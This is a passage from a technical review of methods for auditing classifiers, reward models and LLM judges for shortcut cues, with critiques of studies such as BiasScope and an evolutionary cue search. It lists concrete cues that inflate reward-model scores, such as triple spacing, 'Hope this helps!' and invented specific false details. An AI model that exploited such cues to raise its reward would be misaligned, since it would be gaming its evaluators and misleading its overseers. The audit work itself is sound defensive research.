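| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Mean shift on BERT (points) | Confirmed on BERT | Confirmed on RoBERTa |
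|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | implies | 3.49 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| Negation in hypothesis | contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 | yes | no |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradicts | 3.35 | −6.7 | yes | no |
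| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | no | no |

In total, they confirmed nine patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same result in each of three training runs. Both models were trained on the same data and tested on the same edits, so the difference between them can't come from the odds ratios. For example, across 78 edited pairs for the pattern with an odds ratio of 5.39, BERT's predictions changed but RoBERTa's hardly did.

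The pattern with the odds ratio of 10.01 failed the test on both models, and Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a strong association doesn't guarantee reliance. That conclusion is right, but this pattern is weak evidence for it. The pattern is rare, so only 27 distinct pairs were available, and the average shift on BERT was larger than for two patterns that passed. The reported test statistic is compatible with any effect from a fall of about 17 points to a rise of about 2, and the test had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. An auditor should record such a cue as unconfirmed and make more pairs, rather than conclude that the model doesn't rely on it.

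Ravuru and Srivastava also tested BERT on film reviews, where the patterns were words such as "terrible" and "superb". These words predicted the labels well, but none of the 13 patterns they could test was confirmed, and the average shift was less than one point. They had expected this because such words express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect. The design of the edits also affects the result, since a negative review has to stay negative after "terrible" is removed, which leaves the classifier plenty of other evidence. The result shows that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words, though it comes from a single training run.

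Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the discovery and association steps on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that labels one answer to each prompt "chosen" and the others "rejected". With no target model, the run found patterns in the benchmark but did not show that any evaluator used them. They describe some of these patterns as known biases of reward models, which the data don't establish. In the safety subset, refusing a request for personal information had an odds ratio of 161 in favour of the chosen answer. Refusing is probably the correct response to most of those requests, so any accurate evaluator would show the same association. In another subset, answers of more than 300 words tended to be the rejected ones, which is the opposite of the usual complaint that reward models favour length. These patterns are worth testing as possible cues, because an evaluator could score well on parts of the benchmark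 by relying on them.

### Edits that change more than the cue

Changing a cue without changing anything else in a text is hard. One example is a test from Ye and colleagues that Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran on seven LLM judges in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten the better of two answers to a maths or science question in an emotional tone, and the median accuracy of the five judges from 2026 fell from 97% to 30%.

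Some of this very large drop may be due to lost clarity rather than tone. Both answers in these pairs reach the correct result, and the better one is better mainly because it is clearer. One of the angry rewrites includes the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?" and rushes through the arithmetic, so a judge could reasonably find it less clear than the original. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that only rewrites that keep clarity fixed could show how much of the drop is due to tone.

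Small changes in meaning can also matter, especially when the measured effect is small. A human reviewer checked 100 of the edits that Ravuru and Srivastava had accepted. On a strict count, 5 of the 50 edits for natural language inference failed to preserve the original relation, for instance because "never" had become "rarely". A model that interprets such a pair correctly should become less confident that it is a contradiction. If this happens in one edit in ten, the average can fall by several points even if the model doesn't rely on the pattern, and some of the confirmed shifts are only 7 or 8 points. This explanation is less likely for the three patterns confirmed only on BERT, because a real change in meaning should also have moved RoBERTa's predictions on the same edits.

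Cues often occur together, which also complicates the test. When several patterns appeared in one text, Ravuru and Srivastava usually removed them all at once, so the measured shift is an upper limit on what each pattern contributes. They tested this with a BERT model trained to classify online comments as toxic or not. Removing interjections along with other patterns lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 24 points, but removing interjections alone had no statistically significant effect.

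The simplest way to reduce these errors is to give the rewriting model strict instructions. Wang and colleagues told theirs to keep the answer's length, style and tone, and to leave even its mistakes in place unless the cue required a change. They then checked whether each rewritten answer contained the intended cue. For most cues, more than 90% did, but for "long, multi-sentence bullets" only 77% did, so any measurement of that cue understates its effect.

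They also used three rewriting models from different companies. If one model tends to make an answer friendlier when it adds a list, the others may not, so an effect that appears with all three is more likely to come from the list. This doesn't help with side effects that all three share. For example, any model asked to add jargon will probably make the text harder to read.

When a cue adds text, the comparison version can include a similar amount of irrelevant text. Lukassen and colleagues did this for notes about an AI assistant's supposed identity, such as "Assistant A identifies as Black". Their control note gave the identity "software engineer". The median typed decision model changed about 5% of its verdicts after either kind of note. The changes were an effect of adding any note at all, though without the control they might have looked like prejudice.

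Rewriting can also give an answer some of the rewriting model's style, which the original lacks. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by using the double rewrite from *RATE*. A language model first rewrites an answer to add the cue, then rewrites the result to remove it. The evaluator compares these two rewrites. Both have been through the rewriting model, so much of its style should cancel out.

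### Flips that happen by chance

An LLM judge can give different verdicts on exactly the same prompt, so a flip may be meaningless even when the edit is perfect. Lukassen and colleagues sent each unedited prompt twice to find out how often this happens. On a set of varied user questions, GPT-6.1 Sol repeated 98% of its verdicts, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B repeated about 91%. With either of the last two judges, an auditor would therefore see about nine flips in every 100 verdicts even if the edits had no effect.

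The remedy is to subtract the flips that occur on unchanged repeats. Let the consistency rate CR be the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge sees the same prompt again, and the robustness rate RR the share that stay the same after the edit. Lukassen and colleagues define the excess as

$$E = (1 - \mathrm{RR}) - (1 - \mathrm{CR}) = \mathrm{CR} - \mathrm{RR}$$

In the worked example, a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts by chance, and a cue on its own would change 20. If chance and the cue act independently, both will act on about 2 of the same verdicts. With only two possible verdicts, the two changes cancel out. That leaves 18 verdicts changed by the cue alone and 8 by chance alone, so the auditor sees 26 flips. Subtracting the 10 flips seen when the judge is rerun on unchanged inputs gives 16, which is below the true 20.

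The excess can understate the cue's effect but not overstate it. Let $q$ be the share of verdicts that the cue would change, $r$ the share that chance would change and $s$ the share that both would change. The share of flips after the edit is $q + r - 2s$. Subtracting $r$ leaves $E = q - 2s$, which is at most $q$. This assumes that chance changes verdicts as often on edited prompts as on repeats. It also covers only randomness in the judge, so it does not replace a control such as the "software engineer" note.

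Subtracting the verdict changes that happen by chance can reverse a comparison between evaluators. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 11% of its verdicts after an identity note, but 9% were changing anyway, leaving an excess of only 2 points. Typed decision models hardly ever change a verdict by chance, so the correction barely affects them. The median typed decision model did better than the median 2026 LLM judge in eight of eleven tests when judged by robustness alone, but in only three when judged by the excess.

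Consistency makes very small effects easier to detect, so statistical significance alone is not very informative. For the typed decision models, 81 of 88 combinations of model and test had a significant excess. Lukassen and colleagues counted a bias only when the whole 95% confidence interval lay above 5 points, and 43 combinations met that standard. The 5-point margin is a judgment call, and an auditor could reasonably choose a stricter one for a higher-stakes evaluator.

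Flip rates also depend on how close the original decisions were. In most of the tests, the typed decision models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 60%, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%. An audit set full of close calls will therefore make the same evaluator look far more reliant on a cue than a set of easy pairs would. (Emotional tone was an exception and flipped even confident verdicts, as did fake citations on the better answer.)

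A cue can also change an evaluator's probability without flipping its verdict. For four of the cues, including position and claimed majority opinion, the median typed decision model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 10 points on about a fifth of the prompts. Someone who only needs to know which answer won can mostly ignore these shifts, but they matter a lot when a developer uses the score as a training signal, because training can reward a small change in score even if no verdict flips. In that case, the average difference in score is the more useful measure.

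### When reliance is a fault

Confirming that an evaluator relies on a cue doesn't show whether it should. In the toxicity data of Ravuru and Srivastava, removing religious keywords lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 43 points. Removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered it by 67 points, the largest effect. The test confirmed both patterns, but an insult is often what makes a comment toxic, while mentioning a religion doesn't make it toxic.

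Placing the cue on only one of the two answers can also hide a judge's reliance on it. Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to answers and found that the 2026 judges distrusted them. When the citation was on the worse answer, the median judge's accuracy rose from 67% to 89%. When it was on the better answer, accuracy fell to 31%. Someone who tested only the first arrangement would conclude that fake citations improve the judge, although its verdicts depended on the citation in both. Many of the original tests by Ye and colleagues placed the cue only on the worse answer, so a judge that penalizes the cue would look robust or even more accurate.

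Even here, the judges may not have been wrong, because an answer with an invented source arguably deserves a lower rating. The citations were fake, and some were absurd, such as a Nelson Mandela quotation about birds leaving the nest. Testing the same answers with real citations would show whether the judges penalize false sources or all sources.

If an evaluator is meant to predict what people prefer, we can compare its reliance on a cue with theirs. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each cue, they made counterfactual pairs of answers to 100 questions, asked three people to judge each pair and took the majority view. They then correlated preferences with the difference in the cue between the two answers. Averaged over the five cues, the correlation was −0.12 for the human majority and +0.36 for a reward model, which means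 the reward model tended to score answers with the exaggerated cues higher, although people slightly disliked them.

These averages combine very different cases. The models Bharadwaj and colleagues tested relied strongly on lists, preferring the version with a list about 90% of the time. But people liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For vagueness and jargon, the disagreement was above 50%, which is worse than chance. LLM judges chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

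An evaluator can match people's overall rate of choosing sycophantic answers and still often choose them on the wrong pairs. The reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, but disagreed with the majority on around 41% of the individual pairs. Two judges who each picked the sycophantic answer at random half the time would disagree on 50%. Some of the reward models' disagreement with people will be noise in the human labels, since three people are a small panel and a two-to-one vote could easily have gone the other way.

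For other purposes, human preference is the wrong reference standard. An evaluator that checks whether a proof is correct would be faulty if it scored proofs higher for containing lists, no matter how many people prefer lists.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the origin of these preferences in the reward models' training data. When exactly one of two answers had a list, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. When exactly one had jargon, they had chosen it only 54.4% of the time, yet the models strongly preferred jargon. This suggests that training can amplify a weak pattern in the labels, although the comparison doesn't establish how.

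They then retrained the models on extra examples in which the answer with the cue always lost. The average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by about 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had already favoured lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers slightly less often, so penalising those cues moved the models further from people's judgements.

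## Searching for cues by rewriting answers

Auditors can also combine discovery and testing in one loop. A rewriting model can add almost any describable cue to an answer, so auditors can test each proposed cue immediately and use the result to choose the next one. This can uncover cues that appear in none of the original answers. For example, after testing typing errors, auditors might try odd spacing.

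Wang and colleagues use this kind of loop to find cues that a reward model favours and a reference judge dislikes. In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) look for cues that lead an LLM judge to choose a wrong answer.

### An evolutionary search on a reward model

Wang and colleagues started from 20 handwritten topics, such as drafting a workplace email or asking about an event that never happened, and generated prompts for each. Six open models, most of them small, answered the prompts, and Skywork-V2-8B scored the answers.

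As in the recall test, an LLM then proposed features that distinguished the high-scoring answers. The researchers had reversed the scores it saw, so the answers the reward model scored highest looked like the worst. They did this to prime the LLM to look for faults, since they were searching for faults that earn high rewards.

Each topic starts with 64 candidate cues and goes through five rounds. In each round, a rewriting model adds every cue to answers from a small batch of prompts, and the reward model scores both versions to give $R(A)$. The search drops up to 40% of the cues, starting with the lowest $R(A)$, but never drops one that raises the reward. The reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the remaining pairs to give $J(A)$, and the search drops up to 30% of the cues, starting with those the judge most strongly prefers. Calls to the judge were the main cost, so it makes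 sense to run the reward model first.

The search then compares cues on both measures. One cue beats another if it raises the reward more and the judge also disfavors it more. The search keeps the cues that no other cue beats, then those unbeaten among the rest, and so on until it has 16. An LLM is given each surviving cue's history and the other survivors, and writes four variations on that cue. The next round tests the old and new cues together on another batch of prompts. Over the five rounds, the search tries 320 cues per topic.

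These rounds are the training stage. In the validation stage, Wang and colleagues retested the surviving cues with three rewriting models and checked them by hand, which left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. They fixed this list before testing it on unseen prompts. A cue passed this final test if at least two of the three rewriting models produced a significant effect after correction for testing 17 cues. Ten cues passed for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows six of the 17, with results for GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast as rewriters, in that order.

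| Cue added to the answer | Change in reward | Judge prefers version with cue | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to learn continuously from interactions | +0.84, +0.95, +0.57 | 12%, 11%, 12% | both |
| Suggests a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | +2.80, +3.20, +2.46 | 21%, 26%, 17% | both |
| Triple spaces between words | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 2%, 2%, 2% | both |
| Encourages a believer in a conspiracy theory to gather evidence | +1.73, +2.08, −0.17 | 32%, 55%, 11% | both |
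| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | +0.96, +0.93, +0.88 | 50%, 50%, 50% | reward model only |
| Long bullets in ideas for TikTok videos | +6.37, +0.27, +0.99 | 33%, 18%, 27% | judge only |

The last row shows why one rewriting model isn't enough. With GPT-5 mini alone, long bullets would have had the largest effect in the study, at 6.37 points. The other two models' rewrites raised the reward by less than a point, so most of the increase with GPT-5 mini probably came from something else it changed.

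The rule for passing checks the reward model and the judge separately, so a cue can pass when different rewriting models meet the two conditions. When the cue was advice to gather evidence, Claude Haiku 4.5's rewrites raised the reward but the judge didn't object to them. The judge did object to Grok's rewrites, but they didn't raise the reward. Only GPT-5 mini's rewrites met both conditions. The same is true of a cue in which the answer describes mistakes that get wrongdoers caught. The other eight cues met both conditions with at least two rewriting models.

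Adding "Hope this helps!" raises the score by 0.9 points, enough to turn an even choice into a preference of about 71%, although the phrase adds nothing to the answer. The judge showed no preference either way, so the phrase doesn't count as a bias under Wang and colleagues' definition. It is still a shortcut cue in the ordinary sense, and an auditor who wants to find harmless-looking cues as well as bad ones should relax the condition on the judge.

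The edits look fairly clean. When an LLM tried to guess the cue from an original and its rewrite, it got the meaning essentially right in 93% of cases. That shows the cue was the most visible change, though it may not be what the reward model responded to. Some originals were short, one-sentence refusals, and the rewrite added a second sentence about mental health support or common mistakes. Almost any sensible addition might raise the reward of an answer that short. Adding an unrelated sentence of the same length, like the "software engineer" note that Lukassen and colleagues used, would show how much of the gain comes from the cue.

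### From a typing error to triple spaces

The triple-spacing cue originated in the topic on political opinions. One sampled answer happened to contain a typing error, and the LLM proposed such errors as a cue. The table shows the steps from that proposal to triple spacing.

| Step | Cue | Change in reward | Judge prefers version with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
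| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model disliked the first two cues, so a search that dropped every failure would have ended this line at once. They survived because the judge hated them. A cue that the judge almost never prefers is hard to beat on that measure, and the filter on reward tolerates some negative results. Two steps later the search reached a kind of sloppiness that the reward model likes. The last step gave up some reward but made the judge's dislike much stronger. (On unseen prompts the reward rose by 1.0 to 1.3 points, so the 0.41 was probably a low reading from a small batch.)

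The route also depended on luck. Without that one typing error, the search might never have tried spacing at all.

Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics. The average effect ranged from +2.37 points, for people who want a conspiracy theory affirmed, to −3.68 points, for workplace emails. It was clearly positive in 11 topics and clearly negative in 7. The average over the 20 topics was only +0.07, so a pooled test would have found almost no effect, much as pooling hid the preference for lists in how-to guides. Nobody has explained why extra spaces raise the reward model's score in some kinds of conversation and lower it in others.

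A search can also describe a cue too narrowly. For prompts about made-up events, it found that adding a short, uncited quotation from a named official or agency raised the reward by 1.1 to 1.3 points. In one pair, the original answer declined to confirm a rumour about the video game *Elden Ring*, and the rewrite added an invented denial from the game's developer. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference, so they wrote a new cue by hand that asked for any specific false details that weren't obviously wrong. This cue produced the 2.52-point rise mentioned earlier, about twice the effect of the quotations. They also told the rewriting models not to turn refusals into answers or answers into refusals, which rules out such changes as an explanation for the rise.

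They wrote the broader cue before seeing the test results, so they hadn't tailored it to those results. This case supports their recommendation to read the final cues and the counterfactual pairs by hand. An auditor who took the first description literally might retrain the reward model only against fake quotations and leave its preference for other invented details in place.

### Several rounds or one long list

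The loop is more complicated than asking an LLM for a long list of cues and testing them all. To see whether the added complexity helps, Wang and colleagues compared three searches that each tried 320 cues per topic. One ran for five rounds with four variations per surviving cue, and another ran for three rounds with eight. The third had a single round, in which the LLM wrote four variations on each of 64 cues without seeing any test results.

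Counting the cues found would reward a search for finding the same thing many times, so they used a score that discounts near-duplicates:

$$\mathrm{DABS} = \sum_i R(A_i)\,\Big(1 - \max_{j<i}\,\langle e_i, e_j\rangle\Big)$$

Here the cues are ordered from the strongest effect on reward to the weakest, and $e_i$ is an embedding of the description of cue $i$. The inner product $\langle e_i, e_j\rangle$ is close to 1 when two descriptions mean nearly the same thing. If one cue raises the reward by 2.0 points, and another with a similarity of 0.8 to the first raises it by 1.5, the total is 2.0 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 2.3. The score includes only cues for which the judge's win rate is below a chosen threshold.

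The five-round search did best and the single-round search did worst. But Wang and colleagues ran each search only once, and only six topics produced any cues to compare, so they call for more runs before drawing firm conclusions. Part of the advantage may also come from repeated testing. A longer search retests the remaining cues on new batches of prompts in every round, which filters out cues that scored well by chance, while a single-round search picks the best of 320 cues after measuring each one once.

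Later rounds may also draw fewer ideas from the data. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) describes a similar loop that looked for patterns in nature records, using a dataset that contradicted well-known facts. Over successive rounds, a growing share of the LLM's proposals came from its prior beliefs rather than the data. Most of the proposals failed tests on held-out data. An LLM that proposes cues for reward models could easily drift towards biases described in its training data.

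One remedy is to train the proposer on the test results. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *RewardExplainer* with three open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. Given two answers, the proposer lists behaviours that are stronger in the higher-scoring one. A proposal passes if adding the behaviour raises the lower-scoring answer's reward and removing it lowers the higher-scoring answer's reward. Across three reward models, 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's proposals passed, compared with 38% to 48% of the trained models' proposals.

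This gain is useful, although most proposals still fail. The proposer is also more limited in one respect. It only describes differences between the two answers it is given, so it could not have moved from a typing error to triple spaces. Many of the behaviours it finds are presumably good, so He and colleagues have to filter for those that seem unrelated to quality.

### BiasScope and wrong answers that win

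BiasScope searches for cues in LLM judges. It begins with a library of seven known cues, including length, position, appeals to authority and a claim that experts have polished the text. Its discovery corpus is RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

In each round, a second model called the teacher rewrites every rejected answer to include a cue drawn at random from the library, preserving the answer's outcome as far as possible. The judge under audit compares the rewritten answer with the chosen one and explains its verdict. BiasScope collects the cases where the judge picked the rejected answer and prompts the judge to explain its mistaken reasoning in more depth. The teacher reads these explanations, names the tendency behind each mistake and merges similar tendencies. For instance, if the judge's explanation for picking a padded answer cites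 its hands-on examples as a strength, the teacher might propose a preference for practical examples.

BiasScope then tests the new candidates on JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One answer in each pair is objectively correct. For each candidate, the teacher adds the cue to all 620 wrong answers, and BiasScope keeps the cue if the judge makes any more errors than it did on the original answers. It adds the cues it keeps to the library, and the next round can use them to provoke new mistakes. The search runs for at most four rounds.

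BiasScope uses the judge's explanations only as a source of ideas, which is reasonable when those ideas are then tested. But it will rarely propose a cue that is missing from a judge's explanations, as author and date labels often were.

Lai and colleagues ran BiasScope on seven open judges with Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher. The table gives each judge's error rate on the original pairs and its average error rate over all the cues BiasScope kept.

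| Judge | Cues kept | Original error | Average error with a cue | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% | 4.5 |
| InternLM3-8B | 19 | 45.3% | 50.7% | 5.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 41 | 43.9% | 51.2% | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% | 5.8 |

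The rise averaged 6.9 points and was largest in mathematics, at 11.1 points, where the judges had initially been most accurate. All seven are weak judges by current standards, and some scored close to chance even without added cues. The cues do seem to carry over to larger models. Lai and colleagues used ten cues found on Qwen2.5-1.5B to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, and GPT-4o and several other large models made many more errors on it.

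Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger judges yielded fewer cues. The 14-billion-parameter judge yielded 19 cues and its errors rose by 10.1 points, while the smallest judge yielded 48 and its errors rose by 4.5. These error rates don't support Lai and colleagues' interpretation that the lower cue counts are a sign that stronger judges are less affected by bias. A judge that is already close to guessing has little accuracy left to lose, and random changes in its verdicts will push many useless cues over the threshold.

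Under this rule, BiasScope can keep a cue by chance. Suppose that rewriting an answer without adding any cue flips 20% of a judge's verdicts, equally often in either direction. On 620 pairs, the error rate would typically move up or down by about 1.8 points. BiasScope would keep roughly half of such empty cues, and those it kept would appear to raise errors by 1.4 points on average. The rises in the table are well above this, so chance can't explain them, even though they come from the same pairs used to select the cues. But chance could explain some of the individual cues. For Qwen3-8B, BiasScope kept "moral licensing", the idea that good deeds excuse bad ones, because the error rate rose by 0.4 points, or two or three pairs out of 620. The judge's error rate on the unchanged pairs varied by more than that over the four rounds, from 36.6% to 37.1%.

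The counts also include repeats. The list of 14 cues for Qwen3-8B includes length, which was already in the starting library, and has separate entries for "educational value" and "educational". Some entries in the other lists aren't cues at all. "Algorithm misidentification" describes a judge's mistake about a piece of code, and it is hard to see how the teacher could add that to a poem or a history answer.

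### What the rewrites changed besides the cue

BiasScope does not compare its rewrites with a neutral one. The teacher is much larger than any of the judges, so its version of a wrong answer may be clearer and more persuasive whatever cue it adds. If so, nearly every candidate cue would raise the error rate. The cues found for Qwen2.5-1.5B include preferences for both simpler and more complex explanations, and for both concise and elaborate answers. A judge could have opposite preferences on different questions, but a general advantage for rewritten text would produce the same list. Having the teacher paraphrase the wrong answers without adding a cue would separate these explanations, and would take no more work than testing one extra candidate.

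Lai and colleagues checked whether the rewrites had accidentally corrected the wrong answers. GPT-OSS-120B classified the two answers as agreeing in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the rewritten ones. This difference of about 2 points is small compared with a rise of 10 points, though not with a rise of 0.4. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports a similar human check, in which adding a bias generally didn't change which answer was better. But its filter removed one pair because a rewrite meant to make the rejected answer more beautiful had made it the better answer.

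Length is the bigger problem, because most of these cues lead the teacher to write more. To control for this, Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers to about the length of the originals. They did this only on RewardBench, with two judges, because cutting off answers in JudgeBench could seriously interfere with the judgments.

| Version of the rejected answer | Llama: error | Llama: tokens | Mistral: error | Mistral: tokens |
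|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 183 | 34.7% | 210 |
| With discovered cues | 46.4% | 241 | 54.7% | 276 |
| With discovered cues, cut | 27.9% | 170 | 36.1% | 196 |
| Padded for length only | 58.5% | 375 | 65.7% | 426 |
| Padded for length only, cut | 24.6% | 175 | 29.9% | 199 |

The discovered cues raised the error rate by an average of 20.8 points, and shortening the answers reduced the increase to 2.2 points. Lai and colleagues conclude that length is not the main cause because some of the increase remained, even though almost nine-tenths of it disappeared.

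That may overstate the role of length, since an answer that breaks off in the middle is worse than a complete one. For example, after cutting, the padded answers did an average of 2.5 points worse against the chosen answers than the originals had. The cut answers with discovered cues still produced 4.7 points more errors than the cut padded answers. So perhaps 2 to 5 of the 20.8 points come from something other than length, and the true figure could be higher if the cut often removed the cue itself. A better test would have the teacher add each cue without changing the length, or lengthen the chosen answer to match.

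### Reach, cost and borrowed faults

The search by Wang and colleagues can move further from its starting point. It follows whichever cues do best in the tests, even if no model would give them as a reason, so it could end up at triple spaces. BiasScope stays closer to judges' justifications for their choices, and it keeps returning to detail, explanation and complexity. Lai and colleagues also started it from a different library, made up of five social cues such as gender stereotypes and names. After one round on three judges, it had again found length, complexity and similar cues, and almost nothing social. They suggest that judges are largely unaffected by social biases when evaluating. An equally good explanation is that the benchmark answers and the judges' justifications contain little about gender or race.

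Feedback adds less in BiasScope. Testing candidates in every round, instead of once at the end, increased the number of cues from 27 to 29 for Llama and from 21 to 27 for Qwen2.5-7B. Asking for deeper explanations added two cues for one judge and five for another. These differences don't mean much because the rule for keeping cues is so lenient.

The cost of both systems limited the experiments. BiasScope tests every candidate on all of JudgeBench, so the 48 cues for Qwen2.5-1.5B alone required 29,760 rewritten answers and as many verdicts, not counting the candidates that failed. Lai and colleagues avoided commercial judges because of this cost. Wang and colleagues spend far less on each candidate because they test it on 16 or 32 prompts and keep the larger tests for the end, but the price of the reference judge still restricted them to one family of reward models.

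That reference judge is also the main weakness of their search. Like mining disagreements between people and judges, the search tends to miss a bad cue that both sides favor. The judge can also penalize a harmless feature. One of the ten confirmed cues is adding brief clarifications in brackets, which the judge preferred in only 26% to 39% of pairs. Some readers would welcome those clarifications, and a different judge might not have counted the reward model's preference for them as a flaw.

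BiasScope avoids this problem by testing on questions with checkable answers, so preferences shared by the teacher and the judge can't affect which answer counts as correct. The teacher still determines what the search can find, since it names the cues and writes the edits. With Llama as the judge, BiasScope kept 29 cues when Qwen2.5-72B was the teacher, 19 with GPT-OSS-120B and 9 with GPT-OSS-20B. Lai and colleagues argue that a weak teacher would be more likely to add spurious biases, so the larger number from the stronger GPT-OSS model suggests that the extra cues are real. But a stronger teacher may also get more cues kept by writing more convincing wrong answers. Four of the seven judges are Qwen models, as is the main teacher, which may make it less likely to detect weaknesses that it shares with them.

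Where checkable answers exist, an auditor can use them instead of the reference judge in the evolutionary search, and run the search with teachers from more than one family. Prompts that ask for opinions, advice or creative writing have no such answers, and Wang and colleagues found most of their cues on these kinds of prompts.

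## Building a domain-specific audit set

A cue that sways an evaluator on one kind of prompt may have no effect on another. An audit set therefore tests the cues identified by the searches above on the kind of material the evaluator will grade.

### How far cues depend on the domain

The clearest evidence is a formatting test by Wang and colleagues, in which Skywork-V2-8B favoured lists on 64 how-to prompts but not on 512 mixed ones. Both runs used the same reward model, cues and rewriting models, so the difference must come from the prompts and their answers. A shortage of data is an unlikely explanation, because the preference was missing from the larger set. But a language model wrote the how-to prompts, while the mixed prompts came from existing training datasets, so part of the effect may come from the style of synthetic prompts rather than their topic.

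The effects of some cues vary across domains much more than those of others. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tested seven cues on nine benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. The judge's average score without any cue was 5.84. A claim about what most people think lowered scores by about 2 points on CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, but by about 1.2 points on three benchmarks that depend more on factual knowledge. A cue about the prestige of the source lowered scores by 0.3 to 0.5 points on all nine.

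An overall average can hide a larger effect on one type of question. When Lai and colleagues had wrong answers rewritten to include more actionable information, Qwen3-8B's overall error rate rose from 36.6% to 41.8%. The rate rose from 35.1% to 51.7% on reasoning questions but hardly changed on knowledge questions.

The domain most vulnerable to shortcut cues depends on the cue and the judge, so an auditor cannot rely on testing a single domain. Marioriyad and colleagues found larger shifts on stories than on factual explanations, averaged over all their labels and six judges. They suggest that open-ended criteria leave more room for superficial cues. In their earlier experiment, however, GPT-4o's preference for recent dates was almost twice as strong on explanations as on stories.

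### A suspicious result on Reddit questions

The largest reported difference between domains may come from a mistake in the data. Wedgwood and colleagues found that automated judges agreed with people about 70% of the time on their general corpus. They then had GPT-5.1 judge 10,418 pairs of Reddit comments from two forums, one about legal advice and one about academic life, and it agreed with the users' votes only about 30% of the time.

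If GPT-5.1's verdicts were unrelated to the votes, the two would agree on about half the pairs. Agreement of only 30% means that GPT-5.1 picks the less popular comment 70% of the time, so its verdicts are strongly but negatively correlated with the votes. This could reflect a real difference in taste, but reversed labels would produce the same result if GPT-5.1 agreed with users on 70% of pairs, as it does elsewhere.

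It would be easy to reverse the labels by mistake. Wedgwood and colleagues number the two answers 0 and 1 in their formulas, and a label of 1 means that the second answer won. The Reddit pairs come from an expanded version of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In Stanford's description of the original, a label of 1 means that the first answer won. Copying the labels without converting them would therefore reverse every one. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, and Wedgwood and colleagues don't discuss the possibility.

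Other evidence makes the 30% figure look odd but doesn't settle whether it is correct. Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-Large*, a small model trained partly on votes from these forums, predicts the preferred comment in 79.6% of held-out legal pairs and 74.4% of academic ones. The votes therefore follow patterns that a model can learn from the text. For the 30% figure to be correct, GPT-5.1 would need roughly the opposite preferences on both forums.

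Wedgwood and colleagues report that people on the academic forum preferred concise, informal comments while GPT-5.1 preferred long, formal ones. If the human labels are reversed, correcting them would change the sign of every human $\Delta_j$, and the users would also appear to prefer long, formal comments. For two features of legal advice, $\Delta_j$ was about 16 points higher for GPT-5.1 than for users. One of these features was a focus on facts and formal processes rather than on self-help measures such as surveillance or lawsuits. Correcting the labels would remove a 16-point gap if $\Delta_j$ were +8 for GPT-5.1 and −8 for users, but would not change it if the values were +16 and 0.

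Checking this would take a few minutes. The dataset includes each comment's vote score, so anyone with the processed file can see whether the label matches the higher-scoring comment. Running SteamSHP-Large on the pairs would also work, since an accuracy near 80% on the legal forum would mean the labels are intact and one near 20% would mean they are reversed. Until someone checks, the fall from 70% to 30% is poor evidence that judges and people diverge in specialised domains. Reversed labels wouldn't affect the finding that GPT-5.1 favours formality in academic advice and disfavours legal comments that point to outside resources, because its preferences don't depend on the users' labels.

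Votes are a doubtful standard for legal advice, even when the labels are correct. Stanford warns that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one, and that most comments cite no sources. Voters can see a comment's score, and a high score attracts more votes. A comment needs a score of only 2 to enter the dataset, so some preferences may rest on one or two votes.

Timing is another problem because early comments get more exposure. Stanford's description initially states that the preferred comment must be the later of the two, which removes that advantage, but its list of selection rules requires the preferred comment to be the earlier one. The definition of the time field supports the "later" rule. If the "earlier" rule were the true one, the labels would partly measure exposure, but that would tend to pull agreement towards 50% and could not easily push it down to 30%.

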